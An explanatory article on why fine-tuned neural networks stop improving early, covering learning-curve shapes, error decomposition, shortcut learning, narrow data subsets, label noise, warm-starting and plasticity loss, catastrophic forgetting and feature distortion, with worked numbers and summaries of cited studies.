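# Why fine-tuned neural models stop improving early: catastrophic forgetting, shortcut learning, capacity and task difficulty

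## Fine-tuning, learning curves and early plateaus

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on broad data and training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It is a common way to adapt a general language or image model to tasks such as sorting support tickets, reading scans or solving exam problems. Performance on the target task often rises quickly and then levels off while much of the data or computing budget is still unused. This is an early plateau, whether or not better performance is possible. The model may have lost abilities the task needs, come to rely on a superficial cue, or lack the capacity to represent or store what the task requires. The task may also have a ceiling that no model can pass. These causes call for different remedies, but the flat curve looks much the same under all of them.

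### Training, loss and held-out tests

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. For a language model, pretraining mostly means predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained values.

In supervised fine-tuning, which Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define in the standard way, each example pairs an input x with a target answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

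L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the input and the tokens before it. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far. Each step usually uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. With 1,000 examples in batches of ten, three epochs take 300 steps.

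A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will perform well on new ones. Practitioners therefore also test the model on held-out examples, which are kept out of training. When training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting.

### Two learning curves

"Learning curve" can mean a plot of performance against gradient steps or epochs on a fixed dataset, or a plot of performance against the number of examples, with a separate model trained at each point. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) calls the first a training curve and reserves "learning curve" for the second, but notes that many researchers use the same term for both. "Training curve" and "sample-size curve" are less ambiguous names.

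A plateau on one need not be a plateau on the other. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned open models on four customer datasets at the company Baseten. Past about two epochs the held-out loss got worse and the judged quality of the answers did not improve. Anyone watching only the training curve would have declared the model finished. Yet tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the held-out loss in every experiment they ran, on models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. (That is a gain in loss, which is not yet a gain in judged quality.)

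Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they taught models to write long chains of reasoning. They trained Olmo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on worked mathematics solutions, one example per step. After one epoch, or pass, over 6,400 solutions, it averaged 10.6% on three hard mathematics and science benchmarks. One epoch over 25,600 solutions brought it only to 13.3%, so a sample-size curve drawn at one epoch looks nearly flat. But when they used the same 25,600 steps for sixteen epochs over 1,600 solutions, the score was 35.5%. Part of the difference arises because models trained for only one epoch often reach the length limit before giving a final answer. In the main experiment, on a broader dataset, such models finished only 24% of their answers within the limit, against 89% after 32 epochs.

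The two studies disagree about how many epochs are worth running, but their tasks and metrics are very different. They agree that one curve is a poor guide to the other. A sample-size curve is also hard to interpret without knowing how many training steps each point received, because one pass over a larger dataset takes more steps.

Improvement can also resume after a plateau. In 1899, the psychologists Bryan and Harter described a plateau in people learning telegraphic code. The learners' measured performance stalled while they moved from handling letters to handling whole words. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, recounts the case and adds that averaging different curves over learners or skills can also produce a plateau.

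### A curve that looks flat while it falls

Researchers often describe the sample-size curve with a power law that has a floor:

error(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

Here n is the number of examples, a is the floor that the error approaches, b sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and c sets how fast that error shrinks. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits this form, with loss in place of error, to runs with 4 to 64 million tokens of target-task data.

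With a = 0.10, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the curve gives the errors in the second column of the table. The last column comes from a different curve, with a floor of 0.05, b ≈ 0.395 and c ≈ 0.21.

| Examples | Error, floor 0.10 | Drop from the row above | Error, floor 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.162 |
| 1,600 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.134 |
| 6,400 | 0.1125 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |

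On the first curve, every fourfold increase in data halves the distance to the floor. The gain per added example shrinks much faster, and between 1,600 and 6,400 examples it is one sixty-fourth of what it was between 100 and 400. On a plot with a linear horizontal axis, the right-hand part of the curve looks level even though the error is still falling, from 0.11 at 10,000 examples to 0.105 at 40,000. Viering and Loog recommend a logarithmic axis because a linear one can hide small but real gains.

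Measurement noise makes this worse. On a test of 1,000 items, an error rate near 12% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so noise could hide the whole benefit of the last 4,800 examples. The floor is even harder to estimate. The two curves in the table agree at both ends and differ by about a point in the middle, which a test of that size can hardly detect. At a million examples, their error rates would be roughly 10% and 7%. Someone deciding whether to pay for more data would want to know which curve is right, but couldn't tell from these four measurements.

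Real fits have the same weakness. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines the related curve of loss against model size for six language models, and finds that leaving out the floor changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. The formula is also only a convenient guess, and Viering and Loog rate power laws as no more than a good candidate. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured sample-size curves for ordinary classifiers on tables of data. About 14% broke the expected pattern significantly, by getting worse with more data or by failing to show steadily diminishing returns. For small neural networks the share was 28%. None of these models were fine-tuned, so the figures are a reason for caution but don't show how often fine-tuning curves break the pattern.

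Even a perfect fit would not identify the cause, as Novikov shows with a very simple learner. The task consists of many separate situations, situation k appears with probability p_k, and the learner masters a situation the first time it appears. After D examples, the expected share of cases not yet mastered is Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^D. If K situations are equally common, this share falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−D/K). If a few are common and most are rare, with p_k proportional to k^(−(1+β)), it falls as D^(−β/(1+β)), and β = 1 gives exactly the exponent 0.5 of the worked example. When gradient descent runs on a fixed dataset instead, the error is approximately a sum of components that shrink at different speeds. If those speeds follow a similar power law, slow optimisation produces a training curve with the same shape and exponent as rare situations do.

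The learning rate can also determine where the loss plateaus. In the standard theory for simple bowl-shaped (strongly convex) losses, noisy gradient steps with a constant learning rate η stall at about ησ²/(2μ) above the minimum, where σ² is the variance of the noise and μ measures the curvature of the loss. Halving the learning rate halves that gap. Fine-tuning a large network is not a bowl-shaped problem, but the example shows that a plateau need not be a limit of the model or the task.

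### What a flat score can hide

Accuracy measures how many answers are right, not how close the wrong ones were. If a model choosing between two labels raises the probability of the correct one from 0.40 to 0.49, the loss on that item falls from 0.92 to 0.71, but accuracy stays at zero. A further rise to 0.51 barely changes the loss but makes the answer correct. A plateau in accuracy may therefore hide steady progress. In contrast, Kopiczko and colleagues saw benchmark accuracy improve with repetition while held-out loss rose. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower held-out loss went with better judged quality when the model, dataset and training recipe stayed the same, but was not a reliable guide across model families.

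The choice of test items matters as much as the choice of score. Test items are in-distribution if they are drawn the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they are not. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned location rather than shape. Tests that kept the original arrangement could not have revealed this. A test set split off at random from a fine-tuning subset has the same limitation, because it shares the subset's quirks.

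Fine-tuning loss can also fail to reflect damage outside the target task. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters each to follow instructions, at several learning rates. Among versions of the same model with equal fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

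### Four parts of the remaining error

Learning theory offers a way to divide up whatever error is left. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors. Let f* be the best possible predictor for the task, f_F the best one that the chosen family of models F can express, f_n the member of F that fits the n training examples best, and f̃_n the model that training actually delivers. Writing E for expected error on new cases and averaging over the random choice of training examples,

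E(f̃_n) = E(f*) + [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

The first term is irreducible. In classification it is the Bayes error, the best achievable error rate for a given data distribution (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*). The first bracket is approximation error, which comes from what the model cannot represent. The next is estimation error, which comes from having only n examples, and the last is optimisation error, which comes from stopping short of the best fit. Optimisation error can be negative, since a model stopped early sometimes does better on new cases than one that fits its training data as closely as possible.

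More data reduces the estimation error but not the first two terms, so the floor a includes at least those two. Its height alone therefore doesn't show how much a better model would help. A floor of 0.10 might be nine points of contradictory labels and one point of model weakness, in which case a better model gains at most one point, but the split could as easily be the reverse.

We cannot read each term's share of the error directly off a trained network. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory for neural networks, where the split usually gives an upper limit on the total error and many analyses assume the optimisation error is zero. The split also assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, so a model that has learned the position of stars and moons has almost no error by this measure. This is one reason the four causes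 below do not match the four terms one to one.

### Four candidate causes

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on something new causes a large loss of earlier abilities. If the target task relies on one of those abilities, further training may damage that ability as fast as it teaches anything else. McCloskey and Cohen coined the older name, catastrophic interference, in 1989 after training a small network on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving two. The network lost the ability to do the first set almost at once.

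A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases the task is meant to cover, whereas a core feature predicts it wherever the task applies. A model that already answers most training examples by a shortcut gains little on those examples from learning the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning" in 2020 to cover problems that other researchers called dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, and they noted closely related phenomena in animal psychology and education.

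Limited capacity can mean two things. The model's representation of an input (its internal activations) may lack the distinctions the task needs, or the parameters that fine-tuning can change may not be able to store enough bits to hold the new information in the examples.

Intrinsic difficulty comes from the task and its labels. Competent annotators may disagree about the same item, or the input may omit a fact needed to determine the answer. A model that stops improving when it reaches the limit these problems place on accuracy is not faulty, and more training or a larger network will not help.

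## Why training on a subset of the data stops helping early

Labels and computing time cost money, so people often fine-tune on part of a dataset before committing to the rest. If the score stops rising before they have used the whole subset, the remaining data might still improve it, depending partly on how they chose the subset.

### Random and narrow subsets

Every example in the full dataset has the same chance of being selected for a random subset, so the subset resembles the whole, except that it may miss rare cases. If one kind of case makes up one in a thousand examples, a random subset of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. With a subset of 5,000, that chance falls below 1%.

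A narrow subset is chosen by a rule that excludes some kinds of cases. It may hold only some classes, the scans from one hospital or the items that annotators found easy. Adding more examples chosen by the same rule does not supply the missing cases. Suppose the subset covers 80% of the cases in the target task, and the model gets half of the other 20% wrong. Its overall error cannot fall below 10%, even if it makes no mistakes on the cases the subset covers. As with the stars and moons, a test set split off from the subset would not reveal this. A better check is to score the model on held-out items from the subset and on items from the full dataset. The two scores will roughly agree if the subset is random but differ if it is narrow.

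Subsets of easy items also run out of useful signal sooner. Under the cross-entropy loss, an example pushes up the raw score of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. At p = 0.99, the push is one-fiftieth as strong as at p = 0.5.

Narrow training can even make a model worse at the cases left out. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on one customer task and tested them on the other three. Average scores fell below the base model's on all three, by 0.05 to 0.44. Those were separate tasks, so the results only suggest that the same could happen with omitted parts of a single task. Fine-tuning on some classes of an image dataset, discussed later, is a closer comparison.

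### Drawing out what the model already knows

A pretrained model may have most of the target ability before fine-tuning starts and still score badly, because it uses the wrong label names or writes a paragraph instead of the required one-word answer. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions correctly but gives the answer in an acceptable form only a third of the time. It scores about 23%. If a few dozen examples fix the format, the score rises to 70%. The other 30% of the questions require knowledge that the model lacks, and more examples of the format won't supply it. The score therefore rises steeply over the first few dozen examples and then levels off, although the model has learned almost nothing about the subject.

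Models do not always learn the form of an answer this quickly. In the long-reasoning experiments with Olmo3-7B, part of the gain came from models learning to finish within the length limit, which took many epochs. By contrast, in one experiment discussed in the next section, performance peaked at only 240 examples.

The gain from fine-tuning also depends on how well the base model already performs. O'Neill and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised judged scores by 0.32 to 0.66 on three of their four tasks. On the fourth, a leasing task, the base models already scored well and the gain was very small. These scores don't separate format from knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the large gains came from drawing out existing ability. A simple check is to put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt and grade it again. If most of the gain appears without training, the ability was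 already there.

### When further examples repeat the same information

Once the model has learned the format, another example helps only if it contains something the earlier ones did not. How soon new examples stop adding anything varies a lot between datasets. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of fresh examples, from 5,000 to 15,000, the held-out loss fell by about 20% on the leasing task and about 8% on a security task, and the percentages were nearly the same at all three model sizes. If the smaller models had been limited by capacity, the larger ones should have benefited more from the extra data, and they did not.

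Training on new examples also works better than repeating old ones. With the total number of example passes held equal, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. So adding examples beyond 5,000 still helped on these datasets, though with diminishing returns.

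Users may not notice the improvement from extra data. Extra data reduced loss more on the leasing task than on the other task, but fine-tuning barely changed the leasing task's judged score. The judged tests of the models trained on 10,000 and 15,000 examples used only 50 items each, so a pass rate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, proposes a way to detect redundancy without a held-out test set. The setting is simpler than fine-tuning because the pretrained image model stays frozen, and only a linear classifier learns to separate the classes using the model's activations, or features. The models are CLIP, which learned by matching images to text, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Gupta also uses 50 summary features computed from the raw data.

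The method takes K labelled examples per class and measures how their features vary around the class average. Averaging over classes gives a within-class covariance matrix Σ. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the amounts of variance along perpendicular directions, and pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼλⱼ is each direction's share of the total. The effective rank is

erank(Σ) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the spectral saturation index is

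S(K) = erank(Σ) / K

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give only about 1.4, because the second contributes little. As the number of examples per class, K, grows, the effective rank settles near some value r and the index falls roughly as r/K. Gupta suggests that labelling can stop once the index drops below 0.02, which happens at about 50r examples per class, or 1,500 if r = 30.

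The tests covered 49 tasks with two to ten classes, most of them built from small images such as handwritten digits. Gupta repeatedly doubled K and recorded the change in accuracy, for a total of 492 doublings. The rank correlation between the index and the gain was 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.72. Within single tasks, the median correlation was 0.77, and the correlation was positive in 46 of the 48 tasks with enough doublings to calculate it. But gains shrink as K grows, and K is also the denominator of the index, so much of this correlation comes from the number of examples alone. After controlling for log K, the correlation was 0.32, which suggests that the geometry of the features adds some information, but not much.

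The stopping rule is less useful than the correlation suggests. The index fell below 0.02 in only nine of the 492 doublings. All nine gained little (0.19 percentage points on average), but they all came from two-class tasks using the summary features. With CLIP and DINOv2 the index never got that low, and Gupta recommends watching for a decline from about 0.3 to 0.05 instead. Of the 483 doublings above the threshold, 261 (54%) changed accuracy by more than one point, although Gupta gives the figure as 74.5%. Continuing every time, regardless of the index, would have been right 53% of the time.

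The theory also has problems. Gupta argues that the index stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features, but this holds for rotations and not for stretching. If two unrelated features vary equally, their effective rank is 2. Multiplying one of them by ten reduces it to about 1.06, although a linear classifier can still make the same predictions. In six artificial tasks, the correlation between index and gain was negative every time. Those tasks are weak evidence either way, because Gupta designed them to differ in rank but their measured effective ranks were all between 47 and 49.

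Gupta lists several limits: the method assumes equal numbers of examples per class and well-behaved feature distributions, it misestimates effective rank when K is small, two-class tasks supply few doublings, and the number of examples needed for saturation depends on the pretrained model. The most important limit for fine-tuning is that every test used a linear classifier on frozen features. Fine-tuning changes the features, so the covariance would shift during training and the 0.02 threshold might mean something quite different.

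### When a few wrong labels dominate

Late in training, wrong labels affect a model out of proportion to their number. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples have the wrong label, and the model already gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct answer on each of the other 980. Each correctly labelled example then pushes on the model with a strength of 0.01, for a total of 9.8. On the mislabelled examples, the model gives only 0.01 to the recorded answer, so each pushes with a strength of 0.99, for a total of 19.8. The mislabelled 2% of the data therefore supplies about two thirds of the total push, though this is a rough guide because pushes from different examples can cancel. With further training, the model mostly memorises the 20 mistakes, and adding data with the same share of wrong labels doesn't change the proportions. Correcting those 20 labels could help more than adding hundreds of new examples.

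O'Neill and colleagues had almost no such noise in their training data, because a model revised each answer until it passed the customer's evaluation. Their results on fresh examples may therefore be better than those from a typical dataset.

### A base model that has already seen the task

The subset may also contain little that is new to the base model. Pande, Kumar and Damle (2025) studied an apparent case in *When Fine-Tuning Fails*, using MS MARCO, a benchmark in which a model must find the passage that answers a search query among 8.8 million passages. Their base model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small network of 22.7 million parameters that turns queries and passages into vectors and ranks passages by similarity. It had already been trained on about 9.1 million pairs from MS MARCO.

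They fine-tuned it on triples, each with a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. One dataset had a million triples with randomly chosen irrelevant passages. The other had 503,000 triples with "hard negatives", irrelevant passages that the base model had ranked between 51st and 200th for the query. On each dataset they trained one model by updating every parameter and another with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices. They scored the models by MRR@10, the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, with a query counting as zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten.

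| Training | MRR@10 | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 0.303 | – |
| All parameters, random negatives | 0.262 | −13.5% |
| LoRA adapter, random negatives | 0.256 | −15.5% |
| All parameters, hard negatives | 0.254 | −16.2% |
| LoRA adapter, hard negatives | 0.205 | −32.3% |

Pande and colleagues conclude that the base model was already near its best on this benchmark, so more training could only disturb it. Their experimental design does not support a conclusion that strong. Saturation alone would leave scores flat, but these fell by 13% to 32%, so something in the new training pulled the model away from a solution it already had.

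The change in training recipe is an obvious possible cause. The earlier training used a different contrastive loss and batches of 1,024. The new training used a triplet loss, batches of 128 and a single learning rate, and Pande and colleagues name the reliance on one loss as a significant limitation. Their reported losses are also inconsistent with the loss they describe, which is the similarity of the irrelevant passage minus that of the relevant one, plus a margin of 0.2, with negative values set to zero. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so this loss can't exceed 2.2, but the final training losses for the two hard-negative runs are 2.26 and 3.10. Either the scaling or the loss itself must have differed from the description, and a loss that doesn't match the similarity used for ranking could worsen the results on its own.

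Some of the hard negatives were probably mislabeled too, because MS MARCO marks only one or a few relevant passages per query and can leave other passages that answer it unmarked. That would help explain why the hard-negative runs did worse, though they also had half as many triples.

The experiment lacks a control, which would be a similar model with no earlier exposure to MS MARCO. If the same recipe had raised that model's score to about 0.30 and no further, the case for saturation would be much stronger. If the score had stalled near 0.26, the recipe would be the cause. Without this control, the leasing task is better evidence of saturation, because the base model scored well on it and fine-tuning barely changed the score.

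### Training on part of the data first

Training a model until it plateaus, collecting more data and then continuing from the same model can give worse results than starting again, although it seems like a sensible way to save computation. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split sets of training images in half at random, so neither half was limited to particular kinds of image. They trained one network on the first half until it converged and then on all the data (a warm start), and another on all the data from random initial parameters (a fresh start). The table gives accuracy on held-out images, in per cent, from runs with the Adam optimiser.

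| Model | CIFAR-10, fresh | CIFAR-10, warm | CIFAR-100, fresh | CIFAR-100, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| Three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image network. The warm-started ResNet fitted its training images as well as the fresh one did, so the drop in accuracy was not visible in the training curve. Warm-starting barely reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss function is bowl-shaped. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the ResNet's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

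Training on the first half of the data for only a few epochs was enough to do harm. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs had in effect started over, since they took about as long as training from scratch and their final parameters bore little relation to the ones they started from.

Ash and Adams traced part of the problem to an imbalance in gradients, like the one wrong labels cause. The network already fitted the old images, so the new ones produced much larger gradients. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every parameter by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before training resumes. Shrinking makes the network less confident while mostly preserving its answers, so the old images produce sizeable gradients again. In an experiment that added 1,000 images at a time, shrink and perturb with a factor of 0.6 matched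 the accuracy of training from scratch and was much faster.

Pretraining can still help. When Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on one dataset and then on a varying fraction of another, the earlier training often improved results while the second dataset was small. As the fraction grew, training from scratch frequently became better, and for some dissimilar pairs of datasets it was better at every size. Someone whose fine-tuning has stalled on a subset has a slightly different choice, between continuing from the stalled model and returning to the pretrained one to train on all the data. The experiment is a reason to try the second option, but Ash and Adams did not test it.

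### Loss of plasticity in pretrained models

Researchers now treat the warm-start gap as one form of loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. The network may have trouble fitting the new examples or, as in the warm-start experiment, perform poorly on unseen data. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that several methods for keeping networks trainable helped only with the first problem, making training loss fall faster without improving accuracy on unseen data. Adding altered copies of the images narrowed the gap but did not close it, and common warning signs such as large weights or inactive units did not consistently track test accuracy.

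*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a warm-started network fails to overwrite the features it learned first. The paper focuses on the effective learning rate, which adjusts the nominal rate η for the overall size of the parameters, ‖θ‖. For networks whose output does not change when all the parameters are scaled up by the same factor, the effective rate is η/‖θ‖² under plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ under optimisers such as Adam. If ‖θ‖ doubles while η stays the same, the effective rate falls to a quarter of its previous value in the first case and half in the second. Temporarily raising the effective rate again improved generalisation in the paper's warm-start experiments.

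Do large pretrained language models have this problem? Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Learning other languages helped at first in the larger models, but every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Larger models held out longer. The fitted onset, counted in turns, was

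T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

for P parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The formula puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion training tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Both figures lie far outside the range of sizes tested. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt switches are not necessary. The effect was small, however, and each Vietnamese test used 5 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning runs, so it may say little about a plateau after a few thousand examples.

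In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to ordinary practice. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it did up to 3% worse on following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They saw no such reversal in a seven-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count the smaller model's decline as loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn, and note that it fits their formula. Springer and colleagues attribute it instead to forgetting. They argue that longer pretraining makes the parameters more fragile, so an equally large change destroys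 more of what the model knew.

Changes to pretraining may help. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining, which keeps parameters small, led to larger gains from later fine-tuning. But most people who fine-tune a model can't redo its pretraining, and the evidence for fixes applied afterwards is weaker. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) reset the smallest 5% to 25% of the weights in pretrained image models before fine-tuning. For the smallest of their three networks, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 60.4% on a texture dataset (p = 0.038) but did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The texture result was the best of twelve reset settings, so it could easily be luck.

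Resetting all of a model's parameters is riskier for language models than for small image networks. In *FIRE* (2026), a 100-million-parameter GPT model trained first on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a larger dataset that included those articles. The model showed signs of plasticity loss, but a fully reset model did not outperform it.

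## How forgetting can lower performance on the new task

Researchers usually measure forgetting on old tasks, for example by fine-tuning a general model on medical questions and then checking whether it can still translate French. But forgetting can also lower the model's score on the medical questions, because they depend on things it learned in pretraining, such as drug names, anatomy and arithmetic.

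Fine-tuning tends to preserve only the knowledge the model needs for the training examples. If an update damages that knowledge, the training loss rises and later updates tend to repair the damage. But a held-out question may depend on a fact that appears in none of the examples, and nothing in the fine-tuning loss keeps that fact intact. Losing it lowers the held-out score while the training curve shows no problem.

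### Items gained and items lost

On a fixed set of test items,

new accuracy = old accuracy + share gained − share lost

Gained items go from wrong to right, and lost items go from right to wrong. If accuracy stays at 60% between two checkpoints, 1% of the items may have flipped each way, or 8% may have. In the second case, the model is losing many old answers as fast as it gains new ones, but the two cases can't be told apart from accuracy alone.

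In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a case with larger losses. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 39,000 synthetic problems that they had built from the training sets of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. The last column is derived from the other three.

| Test set | Before | After | Lost | Gained |
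|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.55% | 78.01% | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| MATH | 46.2% | 39.7% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

The 9.1% has to be a share of all the test items. If it were a share of the items the model originally got right, the loss would be only 4.2% of the test set, too little to produce a fall of 6.5 points even if the model had gained nothing. Of the 5,000 MATH test problems, the model therefore lost about 455, or about a fifth of those it could originally solve, and gained about 130.

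Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to catastrophic forgetting, noting that the lost share is larger than the fall. That comparison can't support their conclusion, because the lost share is always at least as large as the fall, whatever the cause. Their results with other datasets and models are more useful. Five other training datasets, cut to the same size, also lowered Qwen's MATH score, to between 23.9% and 40.8%. Two other models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, started below 5% on MATH and improved with every dataset. They had almost no correct answers to lose, partly because they followed instructions poorly before fine-tuning.

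A fine-tuned model can get a problem wrong without having lost the knowledge needed to solve it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the original Qwen writes a long solution that brings in background facts, while the fine-tuned one writes a more constrained solution and gets it wrong. They suspect that fine-tuning suppressed the retrieval of mathematical knowledge, but the model may simply have picked up a terser style from the training data. The next section considers how often such abilities can be recovered.

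Guessing also produces flips. If a model guesses on 400 four-option questions both before and after fine-tuning, on average 75 answers will go from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, even though the model has learned and forgotten nothing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts flips in both directions across many models and subtracts the number expected from guessing on multiple-choice tests. Further training of base models usually brought moderate to large gains on mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting, so Qwen's result on MATH is not typical.

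### How an update damages an old ability

A standard approximation shows what determines the size of the damage. Let L_old be the loss on something that the model can already do, θ its parameters and Δθ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For small changes,

L_old(θ + Δθ) − L_old(θ) ≈ g·Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

The vector g is the gradient of the old loss, so the first term is positive when the change goes uphill on that loss and negative when it goes downhill. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction, so the second term is how much the curvature adds to the old loss. After long pretraining the slope is usually gentle, and the curvature matters more.

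Suppose a model has two parameters that don't interact, and the old loss has gradient g = (0.2, −0.1) and curvatures of 50 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. Increasing the first parameter by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.27, of which 0.02 comes from the slope and ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25 from the curvature. An equally large increase in the second parameter changes the old loss by −0.01 + 0.0025 = −0.0075, a slight improvement. Doubling the first update doubles its slope term and quadruples its curvature term, so the old loss rises by 1.04.

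The same formula describes interference between tasks. A plain gradient step on the target task is Δθ = −η g_new, where η is the learning rate and g_new is the gradient of the target loss, so the first term becomes −η g·g_new. The step improves both tasks if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises the old loss if they conflict. For example, if g·g_new = −0.5 and η = 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.05, ignoring curvature.

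This may explain why performance peaks early. The first steps of fine-tuning often bring large gains, such as learning the answer format, while the parameters have barely moved. Later steps bring smaller gains, and if they keep moving the parameters away from their starting values, the increase in old-task loss due to curvature grows with the square of the distance. If the target task depends on the old ability, its held-out score can start to fall. The approximation holds only for small parameter changes, and it can't be used to tell whether the updates in a real run point in the harmful directions.

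### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early account, based on image models, of how fine-tuning harms useful pretrained features. It divides a network into a feature extractor, which comes from pretraining, and a "head", a final layer that turns features into an answer. Linear probing trains only the head, while fine-tuning changes the head and the features together.

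Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained model computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies it by one learned number. In every training example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns the multiplier 2, so the model is also correct when x₂ is not zero.

Fine-tuning both parts in small steps, starting with a multiplier of zero, raises the multiplier to about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ inside the feature from 1 to about 1.6. Since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, the model fits the training examples perfectly. But the weight on x₂ received no gradient and is still 1, so the model outputs 1.25x₂ where it should output 2x₂. Fine-tuning changed only one part of the feature, and the new head suits only that part. Kumar and colleagues call this distortion and prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. In their setting,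 early stopping doesn't help, because the model never does as well on unfamiliar inputs during fine-tuning as it does with linear probing.

The paper then tests real networks on ten datasets with separate in-distribution and out-of-distribution test items. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing in-distribution (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy out-of-distribution (59% versus 66%). Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both, by about 1 percentage point in-distribution and 10 out-of-distribution. In the toy example, this method starts fine-tuning with the multiplier already at 2, so the training error is zero and the weights don't change.

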